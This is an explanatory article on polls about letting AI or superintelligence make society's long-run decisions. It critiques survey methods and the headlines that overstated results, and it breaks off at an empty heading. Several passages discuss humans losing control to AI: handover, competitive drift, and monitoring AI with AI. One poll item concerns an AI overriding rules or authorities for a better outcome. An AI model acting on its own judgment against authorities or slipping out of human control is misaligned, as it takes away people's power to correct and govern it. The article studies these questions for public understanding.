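# Public attitudes toward letting superintelligent AI make society's long-run decisions, and how such proposals enter mainstream politics

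## What it would mean to let a superintelligence decide

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built a system that experts generally accept as one, but several large AI companies are trying to. In the autumn of 2026, people in the industry began to argue openly about whether such a system should make society's decisions in place of humans. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

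In published polls, the share of respondents willing to let AI decide large questions such as laws, rights and war ranges from under 5% to about half. To explain how a proposal that sounds outlandish becomes one that a politician can discuss, commentators often use the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can back without losing too much public support. A politician who sponsors a policy outside the window can lose the next election even if there are good arguments for the policy.

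### How capable is "super"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. Other definitions differ on whom the system must outperform and on how many tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a very demanding definition, under which the system must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. (In that paper, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a median person.) The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter against a rush to build one, refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, requires only "most" cognitive tasks in its press release *prominent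 scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

The difference in wording matters if the machine is supposed to govern. A system that beat every living person at 60% of cognitive tasks would satisfy the "most" wording and fail the others. It might be better than anyone at mathematics and contract law but poor at judging what a population will tolerate, which is a large part of writing a constitution.

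In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 among the newest models in mid-November 2026. On 21 November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj (2026) wrote *Superintelligence is arriving*. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, described systems that solve advanced mathematics but still make basic errors in multi-step projects. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts nevertheless think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

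### Decisions that outlast the people who make them

A long-run decision binds a society for decades or longer, is hard to reverse, and affects some people who had no vote in it because they were children or not yet born. Adopting a constitution is the obvious example. Three quarters of the states must ratify any amendment to the United States Constitution, and Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments to some principles, including human dignity.

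Setting an income tax rate is not a long-run decision, even if the rate lasts thirty years, because a parliament can change it by an ordinary vote. War is harder to classify, because the fighting may end within a month but the resulting border may last a century.

### From advice to handover

People in this debate often talk past each other because they use "decide" to mean different things. In late 2026 the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, replied that of course some decision-making power will go to AI, and pointed to the coding session he had running at that moment. His example was about software, but Axios was writing about who governs.

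A scale of four steps helps to separate such cases. Suppose that a country wants to rewrite its constitution with AI.

1. Assistance: AI informs or advises, and humans decide. An elected assembly has 200,000 letters from citizens to get through. An AI system sorts them, points out that two draft articles contradict each other and suggests wordings for a right to privacy. The assembly votes on every article, and the voters accept or reject the whole text.
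2. Shared decision: humans and AI each hold part of the power, so neither can settle the whole matter alone. For instance, an article might need the approval of both the assembly and the AI system.
3. Delegation: AI makes the decision in place of humans, who can still take the power back. The assembly passes a law under which whatever text the system publishes takes effect. If the text turns out badly, the assembly can repeal that law by an ordinary majority and restore the old constitution.
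4. Handover: AI makes the decision, and humans cannot take the power back, or in practice could not. The new constitution names the system as its only interpreter and as the only body that may amend it.

A handover is itself a long-run decision, whatever powers it covers. It lasts, nobody can reverse it, and it binds everyone born afterwards.

The boundary between delegation and handover depends on practice as much as on law. The assembly might keep its right of repeal while the courts, the tax office and the power grid all come to run on the system. If, twenty years later, no official knows how to run them without it, the assembly could no longer use that right, and the country would have made a handover without voting for one.

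In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball describes how competition could cause this kind of drift. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even people assisted by AI. Human involvement would then only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to step back. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose control of commerce without anyone intending it, and Ball thinks they could lose political power too.

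Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the Axios report in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, and most of it fits the scale. Amodei favours AI that collects citizens' opinions and helps them find common ground, which is assistance. He has mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, which is delegation, but mostly not of long-run decisions. He calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He does not say whether he would object less if voters could take the power back.

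People may be unable to keep such power over a superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, though he thinks the present path will not achieve this. Mowshowitz, who is more pessimistic, argues that apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover he has seen is worse or likely to collapse. If he is right, delegation to a superintelligence soon turns into handover, and the scale has three usable steps instead of four. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with the first limit depending on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin pointed out, they did not say what that limit should be or who would check compliance.

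All of this applies less strongly to the AI of 2026, which people can still switch off, though not always in time. A person who tells a pollster that "AI" could make some government decisions may well be picturing AI that people can switch off, so the answer is weak evidence of support for handing decisions over to a superintelligence.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Suppose the new constitution takes effect and half the country dislikes parts of it. Political scientists distinguish three reasons those people might accept it anyway.

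A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they had a say: they elected the assembly, wrote to it and voted in the referendum. It has throughput legitimacy when they accept it because the procedure was fair and open, with public sessions, a hearing for the minority and published reasons for rejecting an article. It has output legitimacy when they accept it because the result was good, in that the courts work and governments leave office when they lose.

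When AI only assists, people keep their say in decisions and might even gain more of one, since a machine can read 200,000 letters and no assembly member could. A handover differs because voters might approve it once, but later generations would get no vote that counted. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) raises this objection against people in the AI industry who regard handover to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. She does not see how most of humanity would have consented to it.

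Openness is difficult for a different reason. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper that treats superintelligence as hypothetical, asks whether human law would remain sovereign over entities that reason and act at speeds and scales far beyond human comprehension. If nobody can follow how such an entity makes decisions, it is hard to call the procedure open. The system could publish its reasons in plain language, but citizens would need some way to tell whether it had acted on those reasons.

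The case for letting AI decide rests mostly on results: if the AI is wiser than any assembly, it should write a better constitution. Amodei compares this with a very old argument for autocracy, that it reaches better or faster decisions than democracy does. He doubts that claim, and says that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. This will not persuade someone who thinks the purpose of government is to produce good results. That disagreement is about values, so a more capable AI system would not settle it.

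However, the appeal to results is weaker than it first looks for long-run decisions. It can take decades to learn whether a constitution works, so voters have only a forecast of the results when they choose. After a handover, they could do nothing if the forecast turned out wrong.

### Reading a poll about a machine nobody has met

Very few pollsters have asked about superintelligence making long-run decisions. Most ask about "AI" or "advanced AI", so the first thing to check in any result is what system the question described, followed by who answered it.

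For a random sample, a pollster draws people by chance from the whole population, for example from a list of addresses. The pollster can then calculate a margin of error, which is the likely distance between the sample's answer and the population's that comes from the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin is about

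1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points when half say yes and about 1.4 points when 5% do. Random sampling error therefore cannot explain why one poll finds 5% and another finds 50%. This margin leaves out every other source of error, such as a leading question or people refusing to take part.

Many polls instead use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer, usually online and often for a small reward. Pollsters weight the answers so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. For example, people who fill in online questionnaires may be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age, which could skew the results of polls about AI.

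Careless answers also distort poll results, especially when the percentages are small. Suppose 3% of a population would hand the constitution to AI, and 4% of the panel click at random. On a yes/no question, half of the random clickers would choose yes, and the poll would show 4.9% support. About two in five of those apparent supporters would have clicked at random. If true support were 50%, the same random clicking would not change the result.

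The format of the question also affects the result. When a pollster asks whether people agree with a statement, such as "An AI system should write the constitution", some respondents tend to agree whatever it says, out of politeness or to finish sooner, which inflates measured support. A forced choice asks respondents to pick between two options, such as an AI system and an elected assembly. This removes the bias towards agreeing, but the result then depends on the alternative offered, and people who want neither still have to choose one.

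Summaries of polls need as much care as the questions. The Future of Life Institute released a US poll alongside its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development, and 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure does not support that claim, because the other 95% includes everyone who gave another answer, including anyone with no opinion. The 64% is better evidence for his point. Neither figure measures opinion on who should make society's decisions if a superintelligence exists.

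Even in a poll with a good sample and a fair question, respondents can't draw on experience of living under a superintelligence, as they can with a mayor. A respondent with ten seconds to answer will probably rely on something more familiar, like a chatbot, a film or a low opinion of politicians. Researchers call an answer made up on the spot a non-attitude. One sign of a non-attitude is that the same person gives a different answer a month later, or after a small change of wording. It helps to offer "don't know" as an option and to ask people how sure they are.

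Conditions in the question can affect answers even more. Teslo quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first convinced that it was "fully aligned", meaning roughly that its aims were the right ones. A respondent could agree with that and still refuse to give power to any system a company is likely to build, because they fear that such a system might not be aligned, and the condition assumes that it is.

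## Polls on giving AI the power to govern

*European Tech Insights 2021*, from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, contains what may be the most quoted poll on government by AI. It asked people how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an AI algorithm that would have access to their data "to maximise your interests". Respondents who believed that last part were judging an algorithm they assumed would serve their interests, which roughly matches Scott Alexander's condition that the AI be fully aligned.

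### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The researchers surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China in January 2021. The survey company Netquest and its affiliates had recruited them to an opt-in panel through social media, direct mail and referrals, and gave them small rewards for taking part. The samples matched each population on age and sex. Respondents could say they were strongly or somewhat in favour, or strongly or somewhat against, but they could not answer "I don't know", which the researchers allowed on several other questions. When asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China, 41% of European respondents chose that answer.

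Across the nine European countries, 51% supported giving seats to the algorithm. Support was highest in Spain (66%), followed by Italy (59%), Estonia (56%), Poland (55%) and France (52%). It was below half in Sweden (47%), Germany (46%), the Netherlands (44%) and the UK (31%). In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against.

The 51% figure may not represent a majority of Europeans. It equals the unweighted average of the nine national results, which counts Estonia's 1.3 million people as much as Germany's 83 million. Weighting the countries by population gives just under 50%. If the researchers divided their sample evenly, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the gap between Germany and France, but not the one between Spain and the UK.

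About 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 and 56% of those aged 35 to 44 were in favour, but most people over 55 were against.

This proposal counts as a shared decision on the scale from assistance to handover, because elected members would keep the remaining seats. The researchers did not say how many seats the algorithm would get, so in a chamber of 600, one respondent may have pictured it holding five seats and another 500.

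The same people were less keen on AI when the decision was about their own lives. The researchers told them that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide various matters. About a third of Europeans chose the AI for decisions about their welfare payments or a work visa, and a quarter chose it for a mortgage. They didn't seem tired of voting, since 72% said they would like to vote by smartphone if it were completely secure.

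IE had obtained a much lower figure in 2019, when 25% of respondents favoured letting AI "make important decisions about the running of their country", according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). The two results don't show that support doubled in two years, because the earlier question was about running a country and the later one was about an unstated share of a parliament.

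The 2019 survey also found that 70% of respondents wanted controls on digital transformation to avoid its negative effects. Calvo and Garcia-Marza, whom the paper cites, see a "digital paradox" in the combination of this result with the 25% who wanted AI to make decisions. The combination may not be paradoxical, because the two groups add up to only 95% of respondents and could be entirely different people.

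### Likely voters under 40

American pollsters have put much more drastic proposals to the public. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the overall results for 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, surveyed by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll.

Each of the three AI questions began with a problem: unhappiness with officials and politicians, dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, or wars around the world. Then came the words "If AI continues to improve, would you support a proposal" and one of these:

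- Policy: to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system "control the majority of public policy decisions". Of the respondents, 20% strongly supported this and 21% somewhat supported it, while 15% somewhat opposed it, 34% strongly opposed it and 10% were not sure.
- Rights: to revise the Constitution so that an advanced AI system could "determine the rights that belong to individuals and families", including rights to speech, religious practice and property. Here 15% were strongly and 21% somewhat in support, 18% somewhat and 38% strongly opposed, and 9% not sure.
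- War: to give an advanced AI system authority over "all of the world's largest militaries", in order to reduce deaths from war. The split was 15% and 20% in support, 16% and 40% opposed, and 9% not sure.

Total support was therefore 41%, 36% and 35%. More people opposed each proposal than supported it, narrowly on policy (49% opposed) and by a wide margin on rights and war (56% each).

The rights proposal would be a long-run decision, since Americans would need another constitutional amendment to undo it. The war proposal may come closest to a handover, because it is hard to see who could force an AI system that commanded all of the world's largest militaries to give them back if it refused. Rasmussen did not tell respondents whether people could take the power back in any of the three cases.

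Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) breaks the answers down by group. The percentages below are sums of strong and moderate support, so some may be off by a point due to rounding.

| Group | AI controls most policy | AI determines rights | AI commands militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 41% | 36% | 35% |
| Democrats | 42% | 39% | 38% |
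| Republicans | 46% | 39% | 39% |
| Other or no party | 35% | 27% | 27% |
| Conservatives | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Moderates | 45% | 34% | 33% |
| Liberals | 28% | 25% | 24% |
| Aged 18–24 | 48% | 39% | 40% |
| Aged 25–29 | 53% | 42% | 37% |
| Aged 30–34 | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| Aged 35–39 | 27% | 28% | 30% |

Party made little difference, but conservatives were about twice as likely as liberals to support each proposal. Support for AI control of policy was 54% among people who called religion very important in their daily lives and 22% among those who called it not at all important. These results do not fit the common view that enthusiasm for AI rule comes mainly from secular technologists.

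Support for AI control of policy fell sharply with age, from about half among people under 30 to about a quarter among those aged 35 to 39. If it keeps falling after 40, as it did in Europe in 2021, a poll of all American voters might well have found less support than this one did. Age made much less difference to answers about war.

Some of the answers look careless. About 88 respondents, or 6% of the sample, said both that they had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and that they strongly approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Some of them may have meant it, but "Harris", "strongly approve" and "strongly support" each come first in the published list of answers. Anyone who always chose the first answer would have given this combination and been counted as a strong supporter of all three AI proposals. Even if all 88 did so, excluding them would only lower support for AI control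 of policy from 41% to about 37%. Careless respondents who gave less contradictory answers would be harder to spot.

### Could AI decide better than a representative?

People can believe that AI would make better decisions than politicians and still not want it to make them. To measure that belief, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public opinion on AI for companies and governments, has repeatedly asked participants in its international survey, Global Dialogues, whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

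The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which sums up seven rounds of the survey, puts agreement at 37%. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports 38% in the sixth round and describes the result as steady from round to round. A third report from the project, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, instead reports slightly more agreement in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Each round had only about 1,000 participants, so a change of a point or so could easily be chance, and "steady" is the safer description. In the ninth round, the project found 36.6% agreement, although only 3.7% of participants chose to have an AI decide community matters on their behalf.

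A second, better-known result from the series concerns trust in chatbots and elected officials. In the fourth round, 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the figure does not seem to come from a direct comparison.

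Those two figures do not show how many people trust chatbots more than officials. Assuming everyone either trusts or does not trust each of the two, the share who trust only chatbots could be anywhere from 30%, if all 28% who trust officials also trust chatbots, to 58%, if none of them do. The share who trust chatbots more could be higher still if some people distrust both but distrust officials more. The Project could calculate the actual share from its individual responses.

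Trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests is also very different from wanting it to govern. Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot on a rash or a rental contract might reasonably say that they trust it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 28% of participants thought that an AI system should go against existing rules or authorities when it works out that doing so would give a better result. This question was at least about power, and it drew less support than the question about who could decide better.

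The Project recruits participants through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies. Banks (2025) describes the method in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study that Prolific published. Prolific sets quotas by region, so that if 8.5% of the world's population lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. Where participants are hard to find, anyone in the region can join, first come, first served. Participants then spend about half an hour on Remesh, an online discussion platform, answering questions, writing comments and voting on what others have written.

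*How the World Lives with AI* calls the result a representative sample of the globe. A paper from within the Project makes that hard to accept. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely seven rounds matched the world's population. He divided the population into 2,699 groups by country, sex and age. He then compared each group's share of the sample, *p*ᵢ, with its share of the world's population, *q*ᵢ:

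GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

A perfect match scores 1, and the seven rounds averaged 0.34. About two thirds of each sample would have to move to other groups to match the world's population. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 groups in the right proportions, but an ideal sample of that size would still score about 0.79.

Weighting can correct for the mismatch, but it makes the results less precise because a few people have to represent very large groups. Hadfield calculated that, after weighting by country, sex and age, an average round of 1,075 participants is as precise as a random sample of 189. By the formula in the previous section, this raises the margin of error on a result of 37% from about 3 points to about 7. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduces the equivalent sample to about 96 people, because so few rural people take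 part.

Weighting also doesn't remove the usual bias of an opt-in panel, since Prolific's users are probably keener on chatbots than other people in their countries. The 37% and 58% figures are therefore better evidence about people who take part in online research than about the world's population.

### Lower readings from YouGov and Pew

A more ordinary sample of Americans trusted AI's judgment much less. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April. Only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all. When asked about unbiased decisions, 32% trusted AI to make them and 56% did not. Just over a tenth were unsure in each case.

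YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at tasks that matter in government, though not whether AI should govern. Each respondent saw 15 of 22 tasks, so roughly 750 people judged each one. Only 12% thought AI was already better than people at writing legislation, while 16% thought it was about equal, 47% thought it was worse and 25% were not sure. The share who expected AI to be better at this in a decade was 17%. For both judging court cases and making complex ethical decisions, 10% thought AI was already better and 13% expected it to be in a decade.

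Pew Research Center (2025) has the best sample. It surveyed 5,023 US adults between 9 and 15 June 2025, using a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Pew asked what role AI should play in various areas of life. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country.

That leaves at most 40% who would accept AI having a role in governing, which could be as small as summarising letters for a senator. Pew Research Center found that no more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to play a big role in any of the areas it asked about, so 40% is far too high an estimate of support for AI making the decisions.

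The answers about other areas help show what people objected to. Majorities wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), looking for financial crimes (70%), looking for fraud in government benefit claims (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). But about two thirds wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith. Checking benefit claims is government work, so Americans evidently do not object to AI in government offices as such, but their answers about governing the country were more like those about love and religion than those about fraud detection.

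Coincidentally, IE's 2021 survey also found that 60% of Americans opposed giving an algorithm seats in parliament. Opposition to seats should be higher than opposition to any role in governing, because anyone who wants AI to have no role should also refuse it a seat, while some people would accept a small advisory role but not a seat. Opinion may have hardened between 2021 and 2025, but IE's American sample was probably only about 250 people, too few to tell.

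### The results side by side

| Poll | Respondents and date | AI described | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, cited in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* | 2019 | "An artificial intelligence" | Making important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
| Center for the Governance of Change | 2,769 adults in 11 countries, opt-in panels, January 2021 | An algorithm with access to respondents' data | Some seats in parliament | In favour: 51% in Europe, 75% in China, 40% in the US |
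| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39, autumn 2025 | Advanced AI, if AI continues to improve | Control of most policy; determining rights; command of the largest militaries | 41%, 36% and 35% support |
| Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Prolific participants per round, 2025 | "AI" | Whether it could decide better than representatives | 37% agree |
| Tech and Social Cohesion, on the Project's fourth round | 1,052 participants in 68 countries, 2025 | Their chatbot | Trust to act in their best interests | 58% trust chatbots, 28% trust elected officials |
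| Collective Intelligence Project | Global Dialogues participants, 2025 | "An AI system" | Overriding rules or authorities for a better outcome | 28% agree |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, opt-in panel, spring 2026 | "AI" | Trust to make ethical decisions; unbiased decisions | 23% and 32% trust it |
| YouGov | About 750 of the same people | AI now; AI in ten years | Whether it is better than professionals at writing legislation | 12% now, 17% in ten years |
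| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults, random sample, June 2025 | "AI" | A role in decisions about governing the country | 60% opposed |

### How the headlines changed the questions

IE's Center for the Governance of Change asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but wrote in its report's key findings that more than half of Europeans support "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms". News outlets repeated this stronger wording, which readers would naturally take to mean the whole parliament. The question and the country results appear a few pages later in the report.

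The wording of the Rasmussen poll changed in a similar way when the results were reported. Respondents had considered a revision of the Constitution that would let AI determine people's rights. Rasmussen Reports wrote in its article on the results that more than a third of them would let AI "replace the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court". The paraphrase has some basis, since an AI system that made final decisions about rights would take over much of the Court's work, but nobody had asked respondents about abolishing either one. The Heartland Institute's *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), the sponsor's press release, called the results "shocking" and announced support for "sweeping government powers".

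The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question about policy accurately, but its opening sentence described an AI "capable of running the government more efficiently". Rasmussen had only told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with how effective their officials were. The headline of The Christian Post's *Survey* described likely voters under 40 as "young adults" who "would give" AI broad powers over speech and religion, although 36% of them would and 56% would not. Neither that headline nor Rasmussen's own mentioned the condition that AI continues to improve.

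*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, says that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. However, 58% is the figure for trust in chatbots, and the Project's other publications put agreement about better decisions at 37% or 38%. Unless the Project also asked a separate question about local politicians, the 58% is probably a mistake, and it presents a minority as a majority. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* also overstates agreement by saying that "the global public consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, although most participants did not agree.

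### Which AI the respondents were judging

Only Rasmussen and YouGov explicitly asked people to think about future AI. Rasmussen's condition that AI "continue to improve" was vague, since AI could meet it and still fall far short of any human expert. YouGov gave a date but no level of ability, so respondents had to guess how capable AI would be by then. When the Collective Intelligence Project asks whether AI "could" make better decisions, participants may think of today's chatbots or of AI that does not exist yet.

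None of the pollsters described a superintelligence or said that people would be unable to take the power back. YouGov's results suggest that respondents were not imagining a superintelligence either. Such a system would almost certainly be far better than any human at drafting laws, but only 17% of Americans expected AI to be even somewhat better than professionals at this in ten years' time. Most people polled today about AI in government are therefore probably judging a system that they expect to be no better at the job than the people who do it now.

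## Support for AI advice and support for AI decisions

Pew let respondents reject any role for AI in governing, while Rasmussen asked about an AI that took power away from lawmakers. Because the two polls had different respondents, they don't show how much opinion depends on whether AI advises or decides. A few researchers have asked the same people about both roles. Each time, fewer people accepted AI as the decision-maker than as an adviser, but the size of the drop varied widely.

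### AI that helps MPs and AI that replaces them

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024. They asked respondents to think about the advancement of AI "over the next few years" and then rate their support for two uses of it in politics, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). One was assistance, described as "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", and the other was delegation, described as "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

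Average support in Britain was 2.12 for assistance and 1.40 for delegation. In Japan, the averages were 2.48 and 2.21. The lowest possible score was 1. Measured from that minimum, British support for delegation was only about a third as high as support for assistance (0.40 points against 1.12), while in Japan it was about four fifths as high.

Nearly four in five British respondents gave delegation the lowest possible score. The average was 1.40, so the remaining fifth must have averaged about 3, the midpoint of the scale, and at most about one respondent in ten can have chosen 4 or 5. Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, a press release on the study, reports that 80% "oppose" delegation. That is roughly the share who chose the lowest score, so total opposition, including milder opponents, was probably higher.

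AI assistance was also unpopular. Almost half of British respondents gave it the lowest score too, and the average in both countries was below the midpoint. Pickering and colleagues conclude that "public legitimacy exists for AI-assisted representation", which seems overstated, at least for the UK.

The wording probably exaggerates the gap between the two answers, because the assistance statement mentioned better decisions, while the delegation statement mentioned robots and no benefit. The gap was much smaller among Japanese respondents, who read the same two statements, so the wording can't be the whole explanation unless robots put British people off more than Japanese people. The researchers do think Japanese people are more comfortable with robots.

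The results also leave out many people who had no settled view. The online panels run by YouGov and Rakuten Insight supplied 1,322 British and 2,611 Japanese respondents, but the researchers dropped anyone who skipped a question needed for the analysis or answered "Don't know". This removed about a quarter of the British sample, leaving 990 people, and about a fifth of the Japanese sample, leaving 2,117.

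### Who supports each role

Pickering and colleagues also estimated how support varied with each trait, holding the others constant. The table gives the change in support, in points on the five-point scale, for each step up in a trait. A dash marks an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Trait | UK, assistance | UK, delegation | Japan, assistance | Japan, delegation |
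|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | – | about −0.1 | about −0.1 | about −0.1 |
| Being a woman | – | – | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| University degree | – | −0.16 | – | −0.10 |
| Trust in government (1–7) | 0.05 | – | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Further right politically (0–10) | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| "AI scares me" (1–7) | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| AI has many benefits (1–7) | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
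| Knows how AI can help them (1–7) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In the UK, people who trusted the government were more willing to let AI help MPs, but no more willing to let it replace them. They may trust politicians to use AI well, which would give them no reason to take decisions away from politicians. This does not easily explain the results in Japan, where trust in government was associated with more support for both roles. Japanese respondents who trust their government may assume that it would only delegate to a system that worked.

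The education gap differed more between the two roles. Before the researchers controlled for attitudes to AI, British graduates scored 0.29 points higher than non-graduates on assistance but no higher on delegation. After the researchers controlled for those attitudes, graduates scored 0.16 points lower on delegation.

Right-leaning Britons were more favourable to both roles, much as conservatives were in Rasmussen's poll of young American voters. The researchers write in their discussion that support in Japan was higher on the left, but their estimates of that difference are not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also make no claim about causes. People may decide that AI has many benefits because they already want it in parliament, rather than the reverse.

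### Help with deciding, from people in 69 countries

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) found a much wider gap in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey in 2026, which had 1,103 participants. Asked how they would most like community decisions handled, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf.

A human deciding on their behalf was not much more popular than an AI, at 8.4% compared with 3.7%. Most respondents wanted neither to decide for them, so the low figure for AI doesn't mean that they would prefer a politician. Of the 12.1% who did want someone else to decide, about three in ten chose the AI, although this share is based on only about 130 people.

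Few people chose the AI, even among those who thought it could decide better than their representatives. This group made up 36.6% of respondents, and even if it included everyone who chose the AI, about nine in ten of its members chose something else.

Answers to CIP's other questions followed a similar pattern. AI assistance was more popular than human assistance for local services (46.7% vs. 35.8%), for spending local taxes (47.8% vs. 28.0%) and for setting rules on online content (40.9% vs. 22.2%). Most respondents (77.2%) said that an AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would encourage them to take part. But 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place.

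People were also warier of AI making rules than of AI applying them. A third (33.0%) would rather have an AI quickly reach an answer from existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. Only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground an AI had found among citizens, though 38.0% were happy for it to look for common ground whenever that might be useful. These figures come from separate questions with different alternatives, so small gaps between them mean little, but most of the gaps are large.

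### Refusing an AI that is more accurate

CIP then asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

The usual argument for giving a superintelligence power is that it would decide better than people can. Most pollsters leave respondents free to doubt that, so a refusal may only mean that the respondent thinks AI would decide badly. CIP told participants to assume that AI would decide better, and about two thirds still refused. If they meant it, a company would not gain their consent by proving that its superintelligence writes better laws than any parliament.

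Three problems make the result less decisive. First, "accurate" has a clearer meaning for a weather forecast than for a law on inheritance, because people disagree about what the law should achieve. A participant could accept that AI is more accurate and still doubt that it can identify good rules. Second, some participants may have ignored the instruction and pictured the chatbot on their phone. Third, "the rules everyone lives under" could mean a constitution or a parking regulation, so the question only partly concerns long-run decisions.

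The sample probably makes refusal look rarer than it is. CIP recruits through Prolific, and 67% of the participants were under 35. Younger people were keener on government by AI in IE's European survey, in Rasmussen's poll and in both countries that Pickering and colleagues studied. Still, the remaining 34% did not necessarily want AI to make the rules. Someone who rejects "never" might allow it only once, in an emergency, with a parliament able to cancel the result.

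### Decisions about one person

Americans are also reluctant to let AI make decisions about individuals. In July 2026, a team led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults from an opt-in sample, weighted to match the population. According to the team's report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI to have no role.

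More people accepted assistance, but only a minority would let AI assist without making the final decision, 34% in hiring and 26% in parole. Parole is the only one of the five decisions that is always made by the government, and an official can correct it later more easily than anyone can correct a constitution. If so few people want unsupervised AI to decide on one prisoner's release, it would be surprising if many wanted it to write the criminal code.

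About three quarters of respondents also said that employers, companies and schools should disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements. This is a demand for throughput legitimacy that both people who want AI to assist and people who want no AI at all could share.

### The same budget from different decision-makers

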